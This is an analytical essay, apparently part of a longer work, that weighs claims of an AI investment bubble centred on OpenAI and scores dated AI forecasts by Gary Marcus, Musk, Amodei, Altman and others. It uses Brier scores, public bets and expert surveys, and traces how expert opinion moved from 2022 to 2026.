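Zitron argues that the AI bubble is really an OpenAI bubble. 李 explains in *“雷曼时刻”在逼近？* that Zitron thinks investors' confidence in the whole industry rests on OpenAI's continued growth, and that its failure would make it the Lehman Brothers of AI. Zitron gives three reasons to expect this failure. Answering each question remains expensive, so more users on free or cheap plans can mean larger losses. Spending on data centres is growing faster than the cash they bring in. OpenAI also needs new funding every year.

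The damage would reach other firms through debt. Oracle and CoreWeave have taken on leases and loans to provide computing for customers such as OpenAI. If those customers cannot pay, the data centres may stand partly empty while Oracle and CoreWeave still owe their lenders. Wallstreetcn, which published 李's article, also reported in July that the rating agency S&P had downgraded Oracle's bonds and named OpenAI as a credit risk.

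A failure of OpenAI would not necessarily spread as far as Lehman's did. Lehman relied largely on short-term loans, which its lenders could refuse to renew within days. OpenAI has relied mainly on shareholders, who have no right to demand their money back. In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, similarly told Reuters that the AI boom might end in a crash like that of the dot-com companies, but was unlikely to cause a wider financial crisis because most of its funding did not come from debt. His argument has become weaker since then, because OpenAI and Anthropic now both plan to raise money in the debt markets.

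李 reports that Howard Marks, the co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree Capital, has moved away from Zitron's view, having once suspected that AI might be only a bubble but become more convinced of its long-term value. Marks thinks its abilities to reason and understand context are unprecedented, which makes simple comparisons with past manias misleading. He could be right about the technology and still be wrong about share prices, since investors lost fortunes on railways and the internet even though both changed the world.

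In August 2026 Zitron followed up with a post about what would happen if OpenAI failed. *What Happens If OpenAI Dies?* (Tiarsmith, 2026) summarises his claim that OpenAI needs $100 billion to $200 billion a year to survive. OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, less than half the lower figure, though its forecast depends on revenue tripling.

### The market fall and the predictions of collapse

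On 5 November 2026, shares in companies connected with AI data centres fell sharply. The S&P 500 index of large American companies lost 4.4%. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, links the fall to midterm election votes for limits on data centres. Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026) reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq had its worst day in 19 months. Nvidia lost 9.26%, and two other chip makers, AMD and Micron, each lost more than 17%. The fall put the Nasdaq in a correction, at least 10% below its recent peak.

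Limits on construction would hurt chip makers however good the models were, so the fall is weak evidence about whether LLMs understand anything. Prices were still low two weeks later, just before the Riemann proof, when worries about AI's prospects pushed the main US indexes to their lowest level in seven months.

Anthropic listed its shares that same day, 19 November, and raised about $81 billion, the most any company had raised in a listing. It sold the shares at $83 each. They opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and closed at about $97. By early December the Financial Times put Anthropic's value at $1.4 trillion, compared with $1.5 trillion at the listing price, so the shares seem to have lost their early gains. Investors evidently disagree about what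 the company is worth, but they bought its shares with the prospectus available to them, whereas WeWork's investors walked away after reading its prospectus.

OpenAI has had more trouble raising money. It has cut its latest funding round to $20 billion and given investors more time to decide. Altman says demand for AI shares far exceeds supply, but two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public at a valuation below the $1.25 trillion it is seeking.

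The collapse that critics predicted has not happened so far. Carrigan quotes a 2024 list of what Zitron thought OpenAI would need to survive more than two years, which included raising more money than any startup ever had and cutting the cost of its models enormously. Zitron evidently thought this unlikely, but OpenAI passed the two-year mark and is still raising money. Marcus gave no date in his 2023 essay and said only that the industry "could come to a fairly swift end" at the valuations of the time. OpenAI's valuation has since risen from $29 billion to $852 billion, the valuation at which it bought back employees' shares in August 2026, and it is now seeking one 43 times the 2023 figure.

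Marcus conceded part of this in November 2026, when he admitted that the high valuations had lasted longer than he expected. In an undated newsletter post, he wrote that he expected "the whole thing to collapse, sooner or later". That forecast has no deadline, so no events could refute it. His claim about revenue was easier to check. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate. If the industry was earning $500 million a year in 2023, these two companies now earn more than 200 times as much. That growth is short of the thousandfold increase he called speculative, but their revenue is far more than the tens or hundreds of millions a year on which he feared the smaller startups would collapse.

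Share prices are also high during a bubble, so high prices do not prove him wrong about overvaluation. Dina reports that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, and its need for cash is growing. Stan reports that OpenAI plans to go public in 2027. When it does, its prospectus will give outsiders a much better view of its accounts.

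## How the dated predictions came out

Marcus and his opponents have made many forecasts about what AI would be able to do by a given year. Several of those years are now over, so we can score the forecasts for them, unlike a forecast that the AI industry will collapse "sooner or later".

### How to score a forecast

A forecast needs a deadline and terms precise enough for both sides to agree on whether it came true. A stated probability helps too, because someone who gave a failed forecast a 55% chance made a smaller mistake than someone who gave it 95%. It also helps to write down the opposite claim and compare both with the outcome, because a vague forecast, such as "progress will be modest", may fit no better than its opposite.

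The Brier score turns a probability into a penalty:

penalty = (p − o)²

- p is the probability that the forecaster gave.
- o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

In 2022, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 with 35 points out of 42. On a scale where 0 is the best possible score and 1 is the worst, the superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

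If the model had failed, the superforecasters' penalty would have been only 0.0005. One bad score is weak evidence against a forecaster, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. A judge can check calibration over many forecasts, which Clearer Thinking describes as confidence and accuracy rising and falling together. Events given an 80% chance should happen about 80% of the time.

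A forecaster can score well on an easy question without much skill. Someone who gave "no AGI in 2025" a 99% chance has a squared-error penalty of 0.0001, and someone who gave it 95% has a penalty of 0.0025, both of which are excellent scores. Marcus seldom gives probabilities, so a judge can usually only mark his predictions right or wrong and ask how many people expected otherwise.

### Marcus's seven predictions for 2024

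In March 2024 Marcus posted seven short predictions for the year. At the end of the year he wrote that all seven were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, which OpenAI had announced but not released. He later asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka reversed each prediction, asked whether the original or the reverse was closer to the truth, and gave Marcus 3.25 out of seven.

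| Prediction | Habryka's score | Habryka's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven to ten models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | There were at least 20, from more than ten companies |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | Companies competed hard on price |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage over competitors) | 0.8 | Unclear, because the leading companies had stayed the same |
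| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Clearly true |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Adoption was among the fastest of any technology |
| Modest profits, split seven to ten ways | 0.1 | Nvidia made enormous profits, and few companies shared the rest |

Marcus called the assessment uncharitable and biased. He replied that only about two models had matched GPT-4 when he predicted that such models would become common, and that his prediction surprised people. He was right that the number would grow, but his estimate was too low.

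The dispute over "no massive advance" matters most, because it concerns whether progress had slowed. Habryka thought reasoning models were the biggest advance since roughly the transformer, and noted that OpenAI had trained and tested o3 before the year ended. Marcus answered that he had named GPT-5 as an explicit yardstick when practically everybody thought it was imminent, and that Habryka gave him no credit for this. He deserves some, because in January 2024 one prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 arriving that year at 76%. It did not arrive, so that forecast received a squared-error penalty of 0.58.

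But Marcus gave GPT-5 only as an example of a massive advance, and OpenAI produced one under another name. Even if we don't count o3, which changed between its announcement and its release, o1 was already far better than GPT-4o at mathematics, so half a point seems fair for this prediction.

On adoption, Habryka pointed out that even slow-moving industries were rushing to use AI. Two surveys found that business use was growing by more than 70% a year. Marcus replied that trying a product is not adopting it, and that many companies had not got the returns they expected. His prediction could mean either that adoption would be modest or that only a modest part of it would last. Nobody could judge the second claim after ten months, but it also looks wrong now, at least for Anthropic, whose existing customers have greatly increased their spending.

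Habryka judged Marcus's prediction about profits too harshly. Marcus excluded chip makers in his own review. His original prediction did not mention this exception, but it is reasonable because the rest of the list is about companies that build models. Most of those companies lost money in 2024, so Marcus's prediction of "modest" profits if anything overstated them. He was also wrong that ten companies would share the profits.

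Giving half a point each for the advance and for profits would bring the total to 4.15. Habryka himself thought someone could reasonably argue for four. Another participant advised Marcus to state his predictions more precisely if he wanted them to hold up under unfriendly readings. Marcus said he would respond to a balanced investigation that went back to his 1998 paper.

### The lists for 2025 and 2026

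Marcus next made 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence. In April 2025 he wrote that all of them seemed to be on track. At the end of the year, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct.

That count is believable. AGI did not arrive, models still hallucinated and made reasoning errors, and few radiologists lost their jobs to AI. But nine of the 17 predictions were that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits or light regulation in the United States, and few informed people would have disagreed with those. His forecast that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce in a single year was also very safe.

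Gary Marcus also made a more testable forecast, that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The yearly review *2025 in AI predictions* marked this correct, and judged that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but not four of the ten.

His less confident forecasts did worse, which is some evidence that he was well calibrated. He predicted with medium confidence that European systems would catch up with American and Chinese ones, but no European company had joined the leaders by the end of the year. He also thought AI companies' valuations could begin to fall in 2025, but they rose.

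He suggested, with low confidence, that there might be no "GPT-5 level" model in 2025, by which he meant a model that the community agreed was a huge leap. OpenAI released a model called GPT-5, but it disappointed many people, so he was right by his own definition. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* nevertheless calls GPT-5 a very large improvement on the original GPT-4. Progress came through many small releases, so waiting for one dramatic release was a poor way to measure it.

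His list for 2026 had more varied results by early December:

- He predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. This is on course if AGI requires reliable performance across nearly all intellectual work.
- He expected AI to become an election issue for the first time in the midterms. It did, and voters backed limits on data centres.
- He expected more work on world models and neurosymbolic AI. There was more, though he did not say how much would count.
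- He wrote that household robots would be "all demo and very little product", which also leaves a judge to decide how much is very little.
- He said that 2025 would be known as the peak of the bubble, but investors valued the leading companies far more highly in 2026.

None of these forecasts concerned mathematics, where the year's most surprising AI results occurred, so a good score would not show that Marcus had foreseen those results. He did predict that he would be less accurate than the year before, because he thought the field had become more open to new ideas.

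Some of his older forecasts were riskier. In May 2022 he correctly guaranteed that Tesla would not ship cars that could drive themselves anywhere that year or the next, although Elon Musk had been promising self-driving cars since 2015. He also predicted in December 2022 that people would start to die in incidents associated with chatbots, and reported the first case in 2023. He has also admitted misses, writing that he had been "flat out wrong about investors" and that his description of 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment was overstated.

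### An analysis of 2,218 claims

Short yearly lists leave out most of what Marcus has written. Dave Goldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* covers the 474 posts Marcus published in his newsletter between May 2022 and early 2026. Goldblatt used LLMs to extract 2,218 claims from the posts and compare them with the evidence as of 2 March 2026. He published the results on GitHub as "marcus-claims-dataset".

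Goldblatt analyzed the claims in two ways. He used Claude to give each claim a verdict, such as "supported" or "contradicted". As a more conservative comparison, he used ChatGPT to group the claims into 164 themes and check those against AI companies' own documentation. He then combined the results and concluded that Marcus was right more often than wrong on claims that could be checked against evidence.

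Marcus did best on specific technical faults, such as security weaknesses. Claude judged 57% of his 120 claims about hallucinations to be supported and 41% of his 63 claims about a bubble to be contradicted. In a discussion copied by the site frontpage, Goldblatt said that the evidence most strongly contradicted Marcus's claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, and that Marcus made them more often as the contradictions accumulated.

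Readers in that discussion found serious problems with the scoring. Claude had stored a verdict for each claim but no sources or reasons. For instance, it marked as supported a claim that Tesla's product names mislead drivers and could cause deaths. Goldblatt replied that official investigations and documented crashes supported this claim, but admitted that the dataset included none of that evidence. He also accepted that having an LLM judge claims about LLMs is circular. If Marcus is right that LLMs are unreliable, an LLM's verdicts in his favour are weaker evidence. Goldblatt agreed that without sources the dataset is closer to a first draft than to a final verdict.

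The claims also vary widely in importance. A minor one is that a cat holding a remote control should not have a human hand. A writer who says a hundred times that models hallucinate, and once that the approach is near its limit, can have a high average score while being wrong about the most important claim. Goldblatt's breakdown by type is therefore more useful than his overall result, though it needs updating because it predates models solving famous mathematical problems.

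### The offers to Musk

Bets force people to agree on terms in advance. On 31 May 2022, a day after Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus (2022), in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered him $100,000 at even odds. He listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- Watch a film and say accurately what is going on in it.
- Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
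- Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
- Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of Marcus's tasks. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three, since three separate systems would not count as general. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa and others raised the stakes to $500,000. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) accused Musk of misleading the public about how far AI still had to go. Musk did not reply, so there was no bet.

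Marcus may have been lucky. Models now convert proofs into checkable form, and the leading ones can probably answer questions about novels well enough. Musk would need only one more task, and AI could manage the one on films or the one on code in the three years left. *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a page on the forecasting site Metaculus, showed a 96% chance in January 2025 that AI would manage more than two of the five tasks before 2030, with 99% for novels and 90% for proofs.

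Musk made a much bolder forecast in April 2024, saying that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* recounts that he offered to bet Musk $1 million and that the investor Damion Hankejh raised this to $10 million. Musk ignored this offer too. Marcus's *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* pointed out that, to win, he and Hankejh would need only one piece of intellectual work that the best people could do and AI could not. Marcus was right to call Musk's claim almost certainly untrue, but the failure of such an extreme forecast is weak support for his own view of LLMs.

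### The bet with Brundage

Brundage did accept a bet with Marcus, and they set out its ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and otherwise Marcus wins. Marcus staked $2,000 and Brundage $20,000. In an ordinary bet, those stakes would make sense for Brundage only if he thought his chance of winning was at least 10/11, or about 91%. However, both men promised to donate their full stakes whatever happens, so the result decides only which charities receive the money.

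A panel of judges will have wide discretion. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but may not build ten completely separate systems. Each task should take no more than about $1 million in computation and ten person-weeks of work. For the proof task, a system must convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, using only results that existing libraries contain or that take little extra reading.

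In September 2026, Marcus said that AI had solved almost none of the ten. The panel has not ruled on any of them, so the table gives an estimate based on the evidence so far.

| Task | Evidence by December 2026 | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and twists | Models can process images and sound, but there is no decisive test | Possible |
| Answer questions about a new novel | A review at the end of 2025 thought AI could perhaps do this | Probably met |
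| Write New York Times-quality obituaries without invented facts | Models can look up sources, but the leading ones still often guess | Unclear |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Very high scores on ARC-AGI-3, but trouble with a complex board game | Partly met |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Software can look up each case, but persuasiveness needs human judges | Unclear |
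| Reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Models write long programs, but maintainers would reject many of their changes | Not shown |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No known example | Not met |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No known example | Not met |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little human help | Claude found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm without human input | Arguable |
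| Convert proofs into checkable form | Claude converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Very probably met |

"About none" is therefore hard to accept for the proof task. Fermat's Last Theorem is far harder than most papers the judges might choose. However, Claude worked from a detailed plan, and the bet requires success on all 20 papers.

Whether the discovery task has been met depends on what the judges count as science. The bet requires a "paradigm-shifting" scientific discovery. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis overturned an assumption that many researchers had relied on, but it is a result in theoretical computer science. Models did badly on the test that required them to invent a new training method.

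The evidence on games conflicts. The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are close to what the bet requires, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved them all with an adapted setup. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game and concluded that AI struggles to learn from experience.

The creative tasks seem furthest away. *Hurtling through 2026* checks its author's forecasts for that year about five months early. For game design, the high end of the forecast range was a model that could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a ten-hour text adventure as good as a classic of the genre. Two leading models helped judge the forecasts, and both rated this as clearly not yet achieved, though a Pulitzer-calibre book is an even higher standard.

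Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two of the ten tasks. If it fails at both books and screenplays, it must succeed at all the other eight. Even if each of those had an independent 90% chance of success, he would win only 43% of the time (0.9^8). Marcus remains the favourite, as he was in January 2025, when Metaculus put his chance of winning at 83%. But AI's failure at books and screenplays could help Marcus win even if AI does most of the work that people once thought required general intelligence.

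### Other bets

Alexander's bet about images was much narrower. In June 2022 he bet a reader called Vitor that within three years an image generator would correctly draw at least three of five complicated scenes. He claimed victory early in a post titled "I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months" (listed in Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus*), but the images did not fully meet the terms. By 2025 image generators could draw the scenes. The bet supports his view that specific faults disappear quickly, but it does not test whether AGI will need a new approach. His further bets with Marcus on that question are still open.

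Optimistic predictions about AI have done better in mathematics. Christian Szegedy, an AI researcher, bet in 2022 that AI would progress rapidly in the field, and the proofs of 2026 strongly support his side. The mathematician Daniel Litt bet that AI would not write a paper good enough for a top journal by 2030, but he conceded in 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*.

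### The optimists' deadlines

Many confident forecasts from the industry failed. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the forecasts it checked for that year overestimated AI. It warned that its sample is biased, because people who expect impressive results soon are more likely to make notable predictions about them. AI Forecast Ledger deliberately collects the most prominent predictions, and by September 2026 it had marked one correct and four wrong. The wrong ones included AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

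Musk's forecast that AI would "probably" be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 also failed. If "probably" meant 70%, his penalty was 0.49. He then predicted that superintelligence, which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything, would arrive in 2025 or "next year for sure". Less than four weeks of 2026 remain, and models that complete under half of their assigned research tasks are far from meeting that definition. "For sure" implies a probability of about 100%, so this forecast will likely receive the maximum penalty of 1.

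In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Both reviews marked this wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* added that the number of lines is a poor measure, since AI may write many lines while a person makes the important decisions. For some programmers Amodei was only slightly early, since the jump in coding ability that Willison noticed came in November 2025, two months after the deadline.

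Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 failed more clearly. Newport writes in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that no work outside programming got an equivalent of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Marcus's prediction that agents would be unreliable "except possibly in very narrow use cases" was more accurate. Programming was the exception, and it proved commercially important.

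Forecasters also tended to overestimate benchmark scores for 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Epoch AI did not think they should change their views much as a result. People can agree about future scores and still disagree about AGI, because some think benchmarks are weak evidence about it.

The optimists' record is better in mathematics, where some predicted progress too early and others were too cautious. Aidan McLau, an AI researcher, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so his forecast receives a penalty of 0.36, but AI solved one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, expected world-class AI mathematicians within a year, and he was at most a few months early. OpenAI predicted only "very small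 discoveries" for 2026, but models from OpenAI and other companies exceeded that forecast.

The deadlines for the most important forecasts have not passed. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected systems matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines in late 2026 or early 2027. The mathematical results meet that standard in one discipline, but there is no comparable evidence for most others. Altman expects AGI during the current US president's term, which ends in January 2029.

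### Claims and outcomes

| Claim | Author | Deadline | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An AI wins Olympiad gold (2.3% chance) | Superforecasters | 2025 | It happened |
| No massive advance; no GPT-5, or a disappointing one | Marcus | End of 2024 | Half right |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | Marcus | End of 2024 | Right |
| No system solves more than four of the ten Brundage tasks | Marcus | End of 2025 | Right |
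| AI becomes an issue in the midterms | Marcus | November 2026 | Right |
| No AGI | Marcus | End of 2027 | On course |
| AI can do three of Marcus's five tasks | Offered to Musk, who did not reply | 2029 | No bet; AI is probably on course |
| AI can do eight of ten tasks | Brundage | End of 2027 | Open; Marcus is the favourite |
| Image generators draw three of five scenes | Alexander | June 2025 | Right |
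| AI is smarter than any one human | Musk | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| AI is smarter than any human at anything | Musk | End of 2026 | Almost certainly wrong |
| AI writes 90% of code | Amodei | September 2025 | Wrong |
| Agents join the workforce | Altman | End of 2025 | Wrong outside programming |
| An o-series model solves a Millennium problem (60% chance) | McLau | End of 2025 | Wrong; AI solved one in 2026 |
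| World-class AI mathematicians | Schmidt | 2026 | Right, perhaps a few months late |
| AI makes very small discoveries | OpenAI | 2026 | Too cautious |
| AI matches Nobel winners in most disciplines | Anthropic | Early 2027 | Open |
| AGI | Altman | January 2029 | Open |

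## 2022 to 2026: how expert opinion moved

Most AI researchers never publish a forecast or accept a bet, so surveys are the best guide to what they think. The surveys used different questions and polled different groups, so a change in the figures is not always a change of opinion. Some experts have explained why they changed their minds, which fills some of the gaps.

### Language researchers before ChatGPT

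About six months before ChatGPT came out, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. The results cover 327 people who had each co-authored at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of those who qualified. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a list of statements, then guessed how many of their colleagues would agree.

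| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling up established techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| Some model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Text-only tests can, in principle, measure how well a model understands language | 36% | 47% |

Respondents' guess about their colleagues' views on scaling was the least accurate in the survey. They expected the field to be evenly divided, but 83% of those who took a side doubted that scaling would be enough. More than 72% of respondents also thought the field focused too much on scale, and 51% thought that some problems would require strong assumptions built in by experts, such as symbolic systems. In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, Marcus recalled years of mockery for expressing similar doubts about scaling, but added that he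 had never really been alone.

The statement about understanding concerns what some text-only model could do with enough data and computation, not what GPT-3 could do. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined, so two researchers who agreed about every existing model could still give opposite answers if one used Bender and Koller's definition and the other judged by performance. Agreement rose to 67% when the statement allowed training on images and other data as well as text. We would expect this rise from Bender and Koller's argument, which applies only to systems trained on text.

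The even split also depends on who answered. Among respondents in the United States, 61% agreed that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the field's professional association. If the sample had matched the association's membership, agreement would have been roughly 45% instead of 51%.

### One survey, two dates

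In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. It had asked mostly the same questions 14 months earlier, so this is one of the few direct comparisons over time. The expected date of human-level performance had moved one to five decades closer, depending on the question. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. The earlier sample was smaller and came from only two venues, but that probably doesn't explain such a large shift.

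The same survey shows how much wording matters. Researchers' answers implied an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about taking over every occupation, the implied date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close together. Wesney (2026), in *Futures of Intelligence*, attributes the gap of about 70 years to definitions. Some respondents may also have pictured an abstract machine when asked about tasks and a familiar worker, such as their dentist, when asked about occupations. A writer can cite the same survey as evidence that experts do or don't expect human-level AI within a working lifetime.

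Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI did so 21 months after the survey.

### The 76% figure

The result that critics cite most often comes from a survey of 475 people that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence ran for its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Two-thirds of respondents worked mainly in universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce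 AGI. Marcus later cited the survey as evidence that he had been right.

The phrase "current approaches" is ambiguous. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only months before AAAI published the report. Some respondents might have counted reasoning training as a current approach, while others might have seen it as proof that companies needed a new one. The question also sets no date and leaves out methods that companies might add later, so someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within five years.

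Most researchers in both surveys doubted scaling, before ChatGPT and after it. The drop from 83% in 2022 to 76% in 2025 doesn't show that these doubts eased, because the questions were different and the respondents came from different fields. The 2022 question was about solving problems in language processing, while the 2025 question was about AGI, which is a higher bar.

Another result from the AAAI survey favours Marcus. Of those who answered a set of questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic. But only slightly over 55% of respondents answered these questions, and most of them said reasoning was relevant to their own research. It is also unclear how to count "half" in a case like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, where a neural network wrote every step and a symbolic program checked them all.

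### Asking the same people again

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, which avoids the problem of changing samples. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes superforecasters and members of the public as well as experts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts took part in August and September 2025, 63 of them computer scientists. The others worked in industry, economics or policy research, so "expert" has a broader meaning here than in the other surveys.

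Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem a year after the forecast, which gives the forecast a squared error of 0.81. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025), the panel's main paper, reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance of this happening by 2040. It also reports that the great majority of the panel's forecasts were for far less progress than the leaders of AI companies predicted.

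In April and May 2026, the panel gave its first estimates of when AGI would arrive. To count as AGI, a system on sale had to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of economically important tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2039.

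In the same survey, the panellists forecast METR's time horizon, measured at 80% reliability instead of 50%. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Nobody seems to have repeated the AAAI question about scaling in 2026. The newest survey of researchers was about what should be done about AI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In the AAAI survey, 70% had opposed a pause in research, but the questions and samples differ too much to measure a shift. Still, researchers who expected the technology to stall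 soon would have had little reason to want it slowed.

### Towards the critics in 2025

In 2025 several of the field's most respected researchers publicly criticised LLMs. In March, Fortune (2025) reported that LeCun had told AFP the field would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". In November he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would build world models. He had been making the same argument since at least 2022, so the move reflected little change in his views. Meta had also put its main AI effort under new leadership in the summer of 2025, so he may not have left for scientific reasons alone.

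Richard Sutton's criticism surprised people more. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and supporters of scaling often quote his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. But in September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that LLMs were the wrong starting point. He argued that they learn to predict what a person would say instead of what will happen in the world, have no real goals, and don't learn from experience while in use.

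Marcus and Sutton both think that scaling LLMs will not produce AGI, and Marcus welcomed Sutton as an ally, but they want opposite remedies. Marcus thinks LLMs have too little knowledge built in, while Sutton thinks they depend too heavily on what people have written and that a machine should find things out for itself.

Ilya Sutskever was once among the strongest believers in scaling. On the same podcast in November 2025, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, this time with much bigger computers. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people. He gave the example of a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

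Many people took this to mean that progress was ending. Within days Sutskever clarified that scaling current methods would not stall and would keep producing improvements. But he agreed with the critics that something important would still be missing. He had a commercial interest in the argument, because his new company was betting on research with far less computing power than its rivals.

LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever made these objections before AI had solved any of the famous mathematical problems. But the objections don't depend on mathematics, since a system that proves theorems may still learn nothing from a month of working with a customer.

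### Away from scepticism

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was one of the first well-known sceptics to become less sceptical of large language models. In 2022 he and a colleague asked GPT-3 when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and it gave a date in 2016. He called such answers "cluelessly clueless" in the Economist. A year later, after the release of GPT-4, he told an interviewer that the speed of progress frightened him and had shaken some of his deepest beliefs. He still did not admire the models' writing, and that same summer he complained in the Atlantic that an essay GPT-4 had written in his style was hollow.

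Chollet changed his mind about one system, OpenAI's o3, because of its result on his own test, ARC. In June 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back AGI by five to ten years, partly because LLMs had drawn attention away from other research. When o3 did well on ARC that December, he called it an important breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but said it was not AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He could accept o3 without giving up his earlier claim, since o3 did more than predict text. The following month he announced a laboratory that would combine deep learning with automatically written programs, so he was still looking for something beyond LLMs.

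In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that AI would not be able to write number theory papers of *Annals of Mathematics* standard on its own by 2030. Litt would win $250 if he was right and pay $750 if he was wrong, odds that made sense for him only if he thought AI's chance of success was below 25%. He conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI published ten new results by its model Astra. No AI paper had yet met the terms of the bet, but he told Be Giant that he expected one very soon.

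Litt had noticed in 2025 that the models knew more mathematics than any person but did not do good research, and he inferred that they lacked some essential abilities. Some of those abilities turned out to be easier to acquire than he had thought, and others were unnecessary because the models could make up for them with superhuman strengths elsewhere. He had also wrongly assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. In August he thought the models' best work covered only "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do".

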